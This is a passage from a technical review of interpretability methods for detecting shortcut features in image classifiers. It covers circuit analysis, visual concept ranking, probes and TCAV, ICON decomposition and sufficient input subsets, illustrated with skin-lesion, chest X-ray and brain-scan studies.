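The edge from feature *s* to a later feature *t* depends only on learned weights:

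w_st = **d**_s · **e**_t

The vector **d**_s is the sum of what feature *s* adds to the layers in between, and **e**_t is the direction feature *t* responds to. The weight between *s* and *t* can be large even if the two are almost never active together, so the team multiplies it by the share of cases in which both are active. A weight of 2 between features that are active together 1% of the time becomes 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 between features that are active together 40% of the time becomes 0.2.

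To look for shortcuts, the method picks the feature that most influences a class score and examines the earlier features connected to it. It counts how often each earlier feature is active together with the chosen one in images of that class from ImageNet and two other collections. The team calls an earlier feature spurious if it has a high weight but rarely occurs with the class, causal if it has a high weight and occurs often, and "non-discriminative" if it occurs often but has a low weight.

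In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti as a possible shortcut for the class "freight car" and bird feeders as one for "hummingbird". Both findings agree with an earlier study of ImageNet, so the method can recover known shortcuts. Two examples aren't enough to tell how many flagged features are harmless.

The team checked the edges by setting the ten concepts with the highest weights to their average activation for 50 ImageNet classes and measuring the accuracy, shown here in per cent.

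| Concepts switched off | CLIP | DINO | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 76 | 70 |
| Ten at random | 66 | 73 | 66 |
| Ten highest by co-occurrence alone | 50 | 72 | 62 |
| Ten highest by learned weight alone | 48 | 67 | 60 |
| Ten highest by both combined | 22 | 62 | 44 |

The combined weights clearly identify concepts that the models depend on. But this experiment selected concepts by importance, whether or not they were spurious, so it does not test the graffiti or bird feeder concepts.

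A second experiment tested a known shortcut, the background in pictures of water birds and land birds. Chen's team extracted separate circuits for images with water and land backgrounds, then switched off all features that appeared in only one circuit. Accuracy on water birds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with two types of SAE reached only 53% and 56% on these water birds, and switching off random active features lowered the accuracy to 22%. This is good evidence that the model used the selected features for the shortcut, but the team had to know about the backgrounds to select those features.

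### Is the criterion free of prior knowledge?

The flagging rule also depends on prior knowledge, because it defines a spurious feature as one that rarely accompanies the class in unbiased data. An auditor therefore needs images of the class and a reason to believe the shortcut is rare in them.

In the invented hospital, 80% of the malignant images contain a ruler. On these images, the ruler feature would usually be active together with the malignancy feature, so the method would label the ruler feature "causal". The method could flag it only on images from a clinic that uses rulers less often, and the auditor would have to suspect already that measuring habits matter to choose that clinic. Combining several collections, as Chen's team did, makes the result less dependent on any one of them but doesn't help with a bias they all share.

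A legitimate feature can also be rare. Suppose a blue-white veil, which the SemanticLens paper lists as a valid sign of melanoma, appears in only 10% of melanomas but is strong evidence when it does. It would have a high weight and a low co-occurrence, just like a shortcut.

Chen and colleagues multiply the learned weights by co-occurrence because the weights alone can be high between unrelated features. Flagging features with a high learned weight and rare co-occurrence can therefore also pick up these unrelated pairs. If the rule uses the multiplied weights instead, rare co-occurrence lowers the weight, which makes it harder to meet both conditions. A flagged feature is best treated as a candidate for testing.

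The circuits also represent attention only indirectly, but a shortcut could depend on how attention passes information from a marker in the corner to the rest of the image. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) searches for such a mechanism in a chest X-ray model. It notes that research has shown that medical models use shortcuts, but not how they do so internally.

### Ranking thousands of words

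Another approach starts with words and checks which of them matter to a model. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, test large vocabularies, such as the 20,000 most common English words plus medical terms. They compare this to genetic studies that scan the whole genome without a particular gene in mind. Visual concept ranking has four steps:

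1. A separate model of the CLIP type scores how well each word fits each image.
2. For each word *k*, a linear model finds a direction **v**_k in the multimodal model's activations that predicts these scores (a concept activation vector).
3. The method calculates how much a small step along this direction would change the model's answer.
4. It repeats the procedure on resampled sets of images and keeps the words whose effect differs reliably from zero.

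The effect in step 3 is an average over the N images:

ψ_k = (1/N) Σ_i ∇S(**a**_i) · **v**_k

S is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant", and ∇S is its gradient with respect to the activations **a**_i. Because the method tests many words, it requires a p-value below 0.05 divided by the number of words, or 0.0000025 for 20,000. The p-value shrinks as the auditor repeats step 4 more often, so a significant word has a consistent effect but not necessarily a large one.

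To test the ranking, the researchers trained models on simple drawings that differed in one of eight pairs of properties, such as red or green and square or circle. They varied how strongly each property predicted the label and measured its actual effect on the model's answers. Across 800 combinations, the correlation between ψ and the actual effect was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the method failed for the two position pairs, left or right and top or bottom. Heatmaps work well for position, so the two methods complement each other.

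For two of the successful pairs, the expected words had no significant effect, and the team replaced them after looking at the top results. For instance, "empty" and "filled" became "loops" and "spots". An auditor who searched only for the expected word would have missed the feature.

In the more important test, one property went with the negative label in the training data but with the positive label in the audit images. Visual concept ranking gave the correct direction of the property's effect in 92% of 60 cases. A simpler method, which only correlates the CLIP scores with the model's answers, was right in 18% because it picked up the correlation in the audit images. When the data did not change between training and audit, the simpler method did slightly better.

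The researchers then applied the ranking to OpenFlamingo, an open multimodal model, using photographs of skin lesions. Adding example diagnoses to the prompt improved the model's accuracy for patients with darker skin and lowered it for patients with lighter skin. The words that raised the malignancy score included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The images that best matched these words actually showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists often use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. The words were significant for both groups when the prompt had no examples, but only for patients with darker skin when it did.

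To check this, the team drew purple dots on computer-generated images of skin. The dots affected the malignancy score in the three predicted situations but not in the fourth, which was lighter skin with examples in the prompt. A model's reliance on a shortcut can therefore change with the prompt, so an audit done with one prompt may not apply to another.

A larger version of the model gave lower malignancy scores to pictures with a face or scalp in the background. Janizek's team treats this as a shortcut, but if the risk of malignancy differs between parts of the body, location could be partly legitimate evidence. The generated skin in all these tests contained no lesion, so the results show that ink and background shift the score, but not how often they would change a real diagnosis.

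For chest X-rays, the researchers used 200 normal and 200 abnormal images and about 10,000 words. One of the top words for "abnormal" was "wiring", and the X-rays that best matched it showed pacemaker leads, ECG leads and other medical devices. These devices indicate that a doctor already considered the patient ill, so a model could plausibly use them as a shortcut. Here the researchers did not add or remove devices to test this.

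### Suppressing a feature or blurring its region

An auditor who finds a suspicious feature can test it by switching it off. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) compared this with blurring the part of the image that activates the feature. The classifier was a convolutional network that recognised 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the network's last layer before the classification step, which has 768 activations at each of 7×7 image positions.

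He chose eight features with recognisable patterns, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most. The controls used a random patch of the same image or a random feature. The table shows the average drop in the score for the correct class and how often the prediction changed.

| Intervention | Drop in score | Drop in control | Changed predictions | Changed in control |
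|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur 3×3 patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Suppress feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing a feature at one position had a tiny effect partly because the network averages all 49 positions before classifying the image. But even suppressing a feature everywhere lowered the score only about a fifth as much as blurring a single patch. Sharma suggests this is probably because the classifier combines many features and regions, so the others still provide enough evidence.

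Suppose a ruler raises a malignancy score by 5 points through ten features that contribute 0.5 each. Blurring the ruler removes all 5 points, while suppressing one feature removes only 0.5. An auditor who only suppressed that feature might wrongly conclude that the ruler hardly matters. Blurring can also mislead, because it removes everything in a region, so a large drop in the score does not show that the classifier needs the particular feature that led the auditor there. Sharma's random patches may also have fallen on the sky, and blurring a different part of the aircraft would have been a stricter control.

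The study covers only eight hand-picked features in one network, none a known shortcut. Still, it suggests that auditors should test groups of related features, as Chen's team did with the bird backgrounds, and DRSA's subspaces are already such groups.

However, choosing a complete group is difficult. In the melanoma classifier, Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 units in one layer because their names matched artefacts such as rulers, plasters and red skin. When they then added these artefacts to clean test images, the classifier was only slightly less sensitive to them than before, and a red tint still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Some of the remaining 472 units probably responded to the same artefacts, even though their names did not suggest it.

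## Measuring reliance on a list of suspected concepts

After listing suspected concepts, whether from unsupervised concept discovery or from dermatologists who know their own photographs, an auditor measures how much the model relies on each one. This requires an auditing dataset of held-out images labelled for every concept on the list. The usual tools are linear probes and concept activation vectors (CAVs), which score one concept at a time. Scoring concepts separately can make a concept look important when the model does not use it. ICON decomposition, a method from August 2026, is designed to avoid this by scoring the whole list together.

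### How probes and CAVs score a concept

A linear probe for rulers predicts "ruler" or "no ruler" from a fitted weighted sum of the layer's activations, **w**ᵀ**a** + b. The score is the probe's accuracy on images not used to fit it. For a continuous concept such as age, the score is usually R², the share of the concept's variance that the probe explains.

This score doesn't involve the network's output at all. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore added a second step. Their method, testing with CAVs (TCAV), works as follows:

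1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images. In some of their experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough to define a concept.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of the two sets. The CAV, **v**, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept.
3. For each image of a class, calculate how the class score *f* would change after a small step in that direction, S = ∇f(**a**) · **v**.
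4. Report the share of images for which S is positive.

A score near 1 means the concept almost always raises the class score, a score near 0 means it almost never does, and 0.5 is neutral. Janizek and colleagues used a method called visual concept ranking on skin photographs. It averages S over the images, whereas TCAV only counts how often S is positive.

Even a random set of images produces a direction, so Kim's team refits the CAV with different random images, typically 500 times, and tests whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs fitted between two random sets. The scores from these random CAVs usually average close to 0.5.

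Counting signs makes the score unstable for concepts with little effect. Suppose the rest of the network is linear. The gradient, and therefore S, is then the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. If the true sensitivity is zero, one set of random images might give S = 0.01 and another S = −0.01, and the score would jump from 1 to 0.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out that collecting more examples does not solve this. The CAV's variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, but the sign of a sensitivity close to zero remains close to random. They replace the yes-or-no vote for each sensitivity S with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and α controls how sharply the vote changes around zero. With α = 1, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 give votes of 0.504 and 0.496, while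 a sensitivity of 3 still gives 0.999. Under a Gaussian model, one choice of α makes the vote a calibrated probability that the concept's influence is positive.

The established remedy was to split the examples into groups, fit a CAV to each and average the scores. Schnoor and colleagues recommend fitting a single CAV to all the examples instead, because a CAV fitted to fewer examples is noisier. This reduces random error but not systematic error, which can also make a CAV point in the wrong direction.

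### Encoded without being useful

A network may encode information that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a control version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so the models could not use tense to make the judgement. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one model with 82.8% accuracy. The accuracy was 82.9% when the same model was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, and guessing would give 50%.

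Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the researchers used random starting vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Image classifiers often start from a pretrained network too. ImageNet has a class for rulers, so a diagnostic network pretrained on ImageNet may encode rulers before it is trained on any images of lesions.

Pretraining does not fully explain this. In an artificial task, the networks had to check whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this irrelevant information.

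### When the probe learns something else

A probe can also score well without learning the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted probes for 148 kinds of object to an ImageNet classifier, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. For horses, for example, they then collected images without a horse that the probe had misclassified as containing one, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other images without a horse.

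The second probe's training data contained no horses, but probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy on the original task, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical). The directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

Some of this resemblance is expected, because the second probe's training images were selected using the first probe. The 74% is more informative because it shows how well a probe can do using an object's surroundings or things that look like it. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction. The top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits in the CEO pictures.

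TCAV's second step doesn't protect against this. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to rulers and one that responds to ink marks, and the malignancy score is three times the ruler unit's activation, so the model ignores ink. In the auditing dataset, 80% of the images with ink also contain a ruler, compared with 20% of those without ink. One common way to compute a CAV is to subtract the average activations of the images without the concept from those of the images with it. For ink, this gives (0.8 − 0.2, 1 − 0) = (0.6, 1). The gradient of the malignancy score is (3, 0), so S = 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for every image, and ink gets the highest possible TCAV score of 1.

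A classifier that used only the ink unit would avoid this error. But if that unit is noisy, the classifier will also use the ruler unit, because the ruler unit helps to predict ink. Kim's significance test would not detect the error, because the rulers accompany the ink in every run.

### Disease probes on a chest X-ray model

Probes can also predict the diagnosis itself at different depths of a network. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues used such probes to look for shortcuts in MedCLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on medical images and reports. They kept its image encoder fixed and attached 17 probes, 16 at intermediate points and one at the end. They trained each one to detect either a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart in X-rays from two public collections, NIH-CXR14 and PadChest.

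The two suspected shortcuts were the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and the make of the X-ray machine. The researchers compared how the disease probes performed on images with and without a drain, and on images from different makes of machine. None of the probes learned to detect drains or machines. The table shows the AUC of the final probe, in per cent.

| Task | All images | First subgroup | Second subgroup |
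|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, NIH-CXR14 | 83.9 | 84.0 (drain) | 81.2 (no drain) |
| Enlarged heart, PadChest | 90.5 | 91.7 (Imaging Dynamics) | 89.3 (Philips) |
| Collapsed lung, PadChest | 87.5 | 85.2 (Imaging Dynamics) | 80.1 (Philips) |

The gap between images with and without a drain is only 2.8 points. An earlier study that the paper cites tested a different network on the same collection and found 94.0% with drains and 77.0% without, so the evidence for a drain shortcut is much weaker here.

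The last row is more suspicious, because the overall AUC is higher than the AUC for either machine. The overall figure also covers pairs of sick and healthy patients X-rayed on different machines, so the probe must do better on these pairs than on pairs from the same machine. Since 78 of the 82 test images with a collapsed lung came from Philips machines, it could do so by treating a Philips image as a sign of illness. However, the patients X-rayed on the two machines may also have differed, and 82 positive images leave a wide margin of error.

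The researchers mainly wanted to know how deep in the network shortcuts appear. They measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, confidence rose early in the network for noise spread over the image and late for a local mark such as a red square. In MedCLIP, confidence rose late for collapsed lungs in NIH-CXR14, from the 13th of 16 blocks, and early in PadChest, around the 3rd. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with a local shortcut (the drain) in NIH-CXR14 and a diffuse one (the machine's noise) in PadChest.

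These curves have other plausible explanations. In NIH-CXR14, confidence also rose for sick patients without a drain, as it would if the late layers detected the disease. Among healthy patients, confidence was higher for those with a drain, but because it was measured as distance from 0.5, this could mean a stronger prediction of either health or disease. In PadChest, the images from one make of machine have an "R" in the corner, which is a local mark, and the team accepts that it cannot tell from the curves which kind of shortcut is involved.

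The drain labels are also unreliable. A classifier produced them for the patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images the team inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain". PadChest even contained an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

Even with better labels, the results would be more relevant to classifiers that developers build on top of MedCLIP than to MedCLIP's own predictions. Only the probes were trained on these images, so if they rely on drains, they may have learned to do so from that training data.

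### How ICON scores the whole list

ICON, short for Independent Canonical Concept, comes from Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*. It measures how much of the variance in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome, such as the diagnosis. The procedure has six steps:

1. Put all the concepts and the outcome into one matrix, C′ = [**c**₁, …, **c**_q, **y**], with a row for each image. Put the layer's activations into another matrix, H, with a column for each unit. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
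2. Use partial least squares (PLS) to find a weighted sum of the units, **h** = H**u**, and a weighted sum of the variables, C′**v**, that have the largest possible covariance. Both weight vectors have length 1.
3. Subtract from each matrix what its own weighted sum explains, and repeat step 2 on the remainder. The successive components are orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated with one another. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the matrices.
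4. Calculate the share of the layer's variance that the listed variables explain through each component.
5. Divide that share among the variables, starting with the one that has the largest weight in **v**.
6. Add up each variable's shares over all components. Whatever remains of the layer's variance is the unexplained share.

In step 4, the share for component *i* is

Imp_i = ‖**γ**_i‖² Var(**h**_i) R_i² / Var(H)

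The vector **γ**_i describes how strongly each unit varies with the component, and R_i² is the share of the component's variance that the listed variables explain in a regression. If a component accounts for 40% of the layer's variance and the variables explain half of that, the variables together account for 20% of the layer's variance, and the other 20% counts as unexplained.

The list includes the outcome because a good classifier's activations follow the diagnosis, as does any concept correlated with it. Without the outcome, the measurement would mistake activity that reflects the diagnosis for reliance on such a concept. The outcome also stands in for unlabelled medical features, such as the shape of a lesion's border.

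The shares at each layer, including the unexplained share, add up to 1, so an auditor can compare layers and follow a concept through the network. If a ruler has a large share in the early layers but disappears before the output, the model detected the ruler, but it probably had little influence on the prediction.

### Dividing what two concepts share

Step 5 needs a convention because, if rulers and ink marks usually appear together, the data alone cannot determine which should get the variance they both explain. ICON adds the variables to a regression of the component one at a time, in order of their squared PLS weights. Each variable gets only the variance it explains beyond what the earlier ones explain. Statisticians call this a Type I, or sequential, sum of squares.

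For example, suppose a layer has a single component

h = 0.6 s + 0.5 m

where *s* stands for the ruler (a scale) and *m* for the ink mark. Both have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The variance of *h* is

0.6² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.97

The covariance of *h* with the ruler is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.90, and its covariance with ink is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.86. The ruler therefore has the larger PLS weight and goes first. On its own, it explains 0.90² = 0.81. Ink adds only the part that the ruler does not predict, 0.5² × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.16. The ruler gets 0.81/0.97, or about 84%, and ink gets about 16%, although their coefficients, 0.6 and 0.5, are close.

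Other conventions give very different answers for the same component.

| Convention | Ruler | Ink | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each variable on its own (marginal R²) | 84% | 76% | 160% |
| Each variable after the other (partial R²) | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| Strongest variable first (ICON) | 84% | 16% | 100% |

ICON's convention reduces false alarms. If the component were *h* = *s*, so that the model did not use ink, ICON would assign ink 0%, while marginal R² would assign it 36% and the Shapley average 18%.

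The same convention can understate a real second shortcut. In the example, the model uses ink almost as much as the ruler, but an auditor who reads only the shares might dismiss ink. If both coefficients were 0.55, one concept would get 80% and the other 20%, and chance differences in the auditing dataset would determine which got the larger share. The PLS weights can reveal when two concepts are nearly tied. In the original example, the squared weights are 0.52 for the ruler and 0.48 for ink.

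This measure can also understate reliance on a shortcut that is correlated with the outcome. In the invented hospital, the correlation between ruler and diagnosis is 0.66. If a component were 0.6 times the diagnosis plus 0.5 times the ruler, only 14% of its variance would be attributed to the ruler. If ruler and diagnosis were unrelated in the auditing images, the figure would be 41%. It therefore helps to look for auditing data in which the suspected concepts are only weakly correlated with the label.

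### A simulation with known answers

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on small artificial images of coloured shapes, where they knew which concepts mattered. Of the 100 concepts, 15 influenced the images, and two of these also influenced the label and could serve as shortcuts. The other 85 did not influence the images, so their true importance was zero, but 60 of them correlated with one of the 15. To find the true importance of a concept at a layer, the team calculated how much of the layer's variance came from changing that concept.

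The team trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so it ranges from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement).

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| First inner layer examined | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Second inner layer examined | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
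| Final output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON had a clear advantage at the inner layers but none at the final output, which is a single number that ordinary regression can handle well.

As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concept grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance ICON assigned to it hardly changed. At the second inner layer, ICON's error levelled off with about 250 images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to do as well. When the number of listed concepts rose from 5 to 100, ICON's error at that layer stayed around 0.20, while the other methods' errors rose to between 0.40 and 0.85.

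The comparison favours ICON in two ways. First, the true importance was defined as a share of the layer's variance, which ICON estimates and probes and CAVs do not. The team acknowledges that part of the error of probes and CAVs comes from this difference in scale. Second, the 15 concepts that influenced the images were independent of one another, so the simulation never included two correlated concepts that a network really used, which is where ICON's convention would do the most harm.

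### An inserted artefact in skin images

For a more realistic test, the team took 24,536 images from the ISIC 2019 collection and digitally added a microscope-lens artefact to some of the melanomas. They trained ten classifiers, with the artefact in 0% to 90% of the training melanomas, and audited them all on the same test images, where 10% of the melanomas had it. At the output, the artefact's share of the variance explained by the listed variables (not of the total variance) rose from about 0 for the model trained without artefacts to 43% for the one trained with the most.

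ICON also detected a weak shortcut. In the model trained with artefacts on 40% of the melanomas, the artefacts accounted for only about 1.3 percentage points of balanced accuracy. The early layers of both this model and the clean one encoded the artefact, since it was visible in the images. It faded before the output in the clean model but kept a large share through to the output in the model trained with artefacts. Linear probes and CAVs showed only small and inconsistent differences between the two models.

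The team then checked for false alarms by auditing the clean model on images in which the artefact was increasingly common among melanomas, until the correlation reached 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers throughout, but the probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12%. In a similar test, the team added a timestamp, which no model had seen in training, to images that already had the microscope artefact. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1%, while one type of CAV gave it about 9% and another gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the auditing dataset.

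The researchers assumed that an artefact absent from training has no importance in the last layers. This is reasonable, but an unfamiliar object can also disrupt a classifier, as Winkler's scale bars may have done. If the artefact affected the clean model, ICON might have attributed that effect to the diagnosis when artefact and diagnosis were strongly correlated. This is less likely at the start of the test, when the correlation was only 0.30 and ICON's score was already below 1%.

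### Binge drinking and brain age

In the last two experiments, nobody knew the right answer in advance. Both used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and a list of 30 concepts that included sex, income, blood pressure and scanner settings.

The first network distinguished middle-aged and older people who binge-drink at least weekly from people who never do. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it seemed to have found a weak sign of binge drinking in the brain. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the output to sex, more than to any other concept. After ICON accounted for sex, binge drinking explained almost none of the variance. A probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave weight to body-mass index, past addiction and binge drinking too, so its results didn't show clearly what the network had learned.

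To check ICON's answer, the team trained the network again on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, eliminating two thirds of the advantage over guessing. The size of the original advantage is also consistent with the network relying on sex. In the first sample, the correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23, so if both were evenly split, a rule that used only sex would be right (1 + 0.23)/2 = 61.5% of the time.

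The remaining 3.3 points may reflect a small real signal that ICON missed, or chance, since the test group had only about 1,200 people. The check is good evidence that the data contained little predictive information besides sex, but because it required a new network, it is somewhat less direct evidence about how the first network reached its answers.

The second network predicted people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope the gap between predicted and actual age can reveal accelerated ageing caused by disease, but the gap would be misleading if the network relied on scanner settings or social factors. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the predictions to age and less than 1% to the other concepts it selected from the list, leaving about 22% unexplained.

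The probe ranked employment status highest after age, followed by sex, reaction time, household income and blood pressure. Employment status could easily rank this high without any shortcut. Retired people are older, so even a perfect prediction of someone's age is a good clue to whether they still work.

The team ran two checks on eight concepts, taking the five that each method ranked highest after age, two of which were the same. In the first check, they selected test groups in which a concept no longer correlated with age. If the network had used that concept as a stand-in for age, its error should have risen. The error did not change significantly for any of the six concepts they could test, and the largest average change was 0.069 years. They could not test acquisition date and employment status, which were the top choices of ICON and the probe.

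The second check was a conditional independence test, which measures whether the prediction is still linked to a concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. It found a link for acquisition date, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use, the three concepts ICON had ranked highest after age, but none for the three that only the probe had ranked highly. Blood pressure, which both methods ranked fifth, narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0065 against 0.00625), so the match with ICON is slightly less clear than it seems. Like ICON, though, both checks indicated that none of these concepts has much influence.

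The unexplained 22% matters more for the medical question, because the gap between predicted and actual age comes largely from the part of the prediction that age does not explain. ICON shows that the listed concepts account for very little of this part, but it cannot show whether the rest reflects disease, random error or an unlisted artefact.

### What ICON can miss

ICON measures only linear relationships. Suppose a unit responds when the camera was either too close or too far away. If both occur equally often, the unit's activation has no linear correlation with zoom, so zoom would get a share of zero even if the model relied on it. The unexplained share therefore includes nonlinear effects like this one as well as the effects of concepts missing from the list.

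In the skin-cancer models, the unexplained share was about 80% or more at every inner layer. Much of this may be harmless detail about the skin, but it could also include a shortcut. A large unexplained share means that the list is incomplete or the encoding is nonlinear, but ICON cannot identify any missing concepts. Rane and colleagues recommend listing every concept for which labels exist, since long lists did not reduce ICON's accuracy in the simulation.

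ICON is also observational. It finds patterns in activations without changing the images or the network, so a concept could explain much of a layer because it accompanies an unlisted feature that the model uses. The team recommends confirming each suspected concept with a separate test, as they did with the brain scans. Altering the images or removing a concept's direction from the activations can also provide confirmation.

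So far, the published tests of ICON come from its developers. They have released their code, and the skin images are public, so other groups could repeat the simulation and the skin-cancer experiment.

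## Finding small input subsets that keep a model confident

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed searching for a small part of the input that keeps the model confident when the rest is removed. Unlike ICON, this method needs no list of labelled concepts. If a model still gives a photograph of a mole a malignancy score of 99% when only a piece of ruler is visible, the ruler alone is enough for that score. The search can also return pixels that mean nothing to a person, and some of the same researchers later used it to study overinterpretation.

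### Masking features one at a time

Let f(**x**) be the model's confidence in the class it predicts, and let **x**_S be the same input with every feature outside the set S masked. A sufficient input subset (SIS) is a minimal set S for which f(**x**_S) is at least τ, a threshold that the auditor chooses. The procedure for finding one has four steps:

1. Mask each visible feature in turn and record the model's confidence without it.
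2. Permanently mask the feature whose loss hurts the confidence least.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until no feature is visible.
4. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored features are the subset.

The procedure masks a feature by replacing it with its average value in the data. Zeros are a common alternative, but the team found they affected predictions more. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a commercial classifier whose internals are secret.

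For example, suppose a model adds up the weights of the features in its input, which are 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.10 for D. The threshold is 0.65.

| Feature masked | Still visible | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | 1.00 |
| D | A, B, C | 0.90 |
| C | A, B | 0.70 |
| B | A | 0.40 |
| A | None | 0.00 |

Restoring A raises the confidence to 0.40, and then restoring B as well raises it to 0.70, which is above the threshold, so the subset is {A, B}. A is necessary because B, C and D together reach only 0.60, but B is not, because A, C and D together also reach 0.70.

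The procedure masks every feature, even after the confidence has dropped below the threshold τ, because a neural network's confidence can recover as more features disappear. For example, it might be 0.60 with 300 pixels visible and 0.80 with 40, and a search that stopped at the first drop would miss the smaller set. The procedure guarantees that removing any single feature from the subset it finds takes the confidence below τ, but it doesn't try every combination, so a smaller subset may exist.

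The method also can't explain a prediction if the model already reaches the threshold for it on a completely masked input. In the invented hospital, 80% of the lesions are benign, so the network might call an average-coloured image benign with high confidence, and no subset could then explain a benign prediction.

### When several subsets are sufficient

Suppose a network gives a photograph a malignancy score of 0.9 if it contains both A and B, or both C and D, and 0.1 otherwise. A and B might be a ruler's tick marks and numbers, and C and D a lesion's ragged border and uneven colour. If the rest of the photograph stays visible, masking any one feature leaves the other pair complete, so the score stays at 0.9 and all four features rank equally.

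The result depends on how the software breaks the tie. If it masks A first, it masks B next, because the score then depends only on C and D. Restoring the features in reverse order gives {C, D}. If the software masks D first, the result is {A, B}. An auditor could therefore conclude either that the model relies on the lesion or that it relies on the ruler. Neither pair is necessary, since the score stays at 0.9 when only that pair is masked.

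For this reason, Carter and colleagues mask the first subset they find and search the remaining features for another. They repeat this until the model's confidence on the remaining features falls below the threshold. In this example, the procedure finds both pairs. If the model had needed both pairs at once, it would have returned a single subset of four features. The subsets never overlap, which keeps their number manageable but excludes some alternatives. In the additive example, {A, C, D} would never appear, because A already belongs to the first subset.

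Ties also affect real networks. In a later experiment, the pixels that mattered to one network seemed to lie along the bottom border of the images. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to break ties moved these pixels towards the centre, which showed that the border pattern came from the software rather than the network.

### A faster version for large images

For an input with p features, the procedure runs the model p(p + 1)/2 times to find one subset. A 32×32 image needs about 525,000 runs, which took 30 to 60 seconds. A 299×299 image would need about 4 billion runs.

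Carter and colleagues therefore introduced Batched Gradient SIS in their study of overinterpretation. It uses a mask M with an entry for each pixel, 0 if the pixel is visible and 1 if it is masked, and calculates how the confidence would change if each entry rose slightly. For a visible pixel *i* with a single colour value, this is

∂f/∂M_i = −x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

which is gradient × input with the sign reversed. In the additive example, if each visible feature has the value 1, the derivatives for A to D are −0.40, −0.30, −0.20 and −0.10. D has the highest value, so it goes first, as before. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all pixels, and the method then masks 100 pixels at once. A 299×299 image needs about 900 such passes, and a batch of 32 images took one to two minutes.

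The faster version needs access to gradients, which a secret commercial model does not provide. A gradient also predicts only the effect of a small change, and masking a pixel completely can have a different effect. The subsets are still sufficient, because the last step checks them on the model, but they may be larger than necessary. They may also be in different parts of the image from the subsets that the original procedure finds. On small images, the faster version favoured pixels near the edges more than the original procedure did.

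### Overinterpretation in two image collections

The overinterpretation study (final version 2021) applied these procedures to convolutional networks that were standard at the time. One set of experiments used CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32 photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and ships. For images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the average sufficient subset contained 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels.

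The researchers then kept only the 5% of pixels that the procedure masked last, about 51 per image, and blanked out the rest. They compared these with 51 pixels chosen at random. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last two rows show results for new networks trained only on images with 5% of their pixels.

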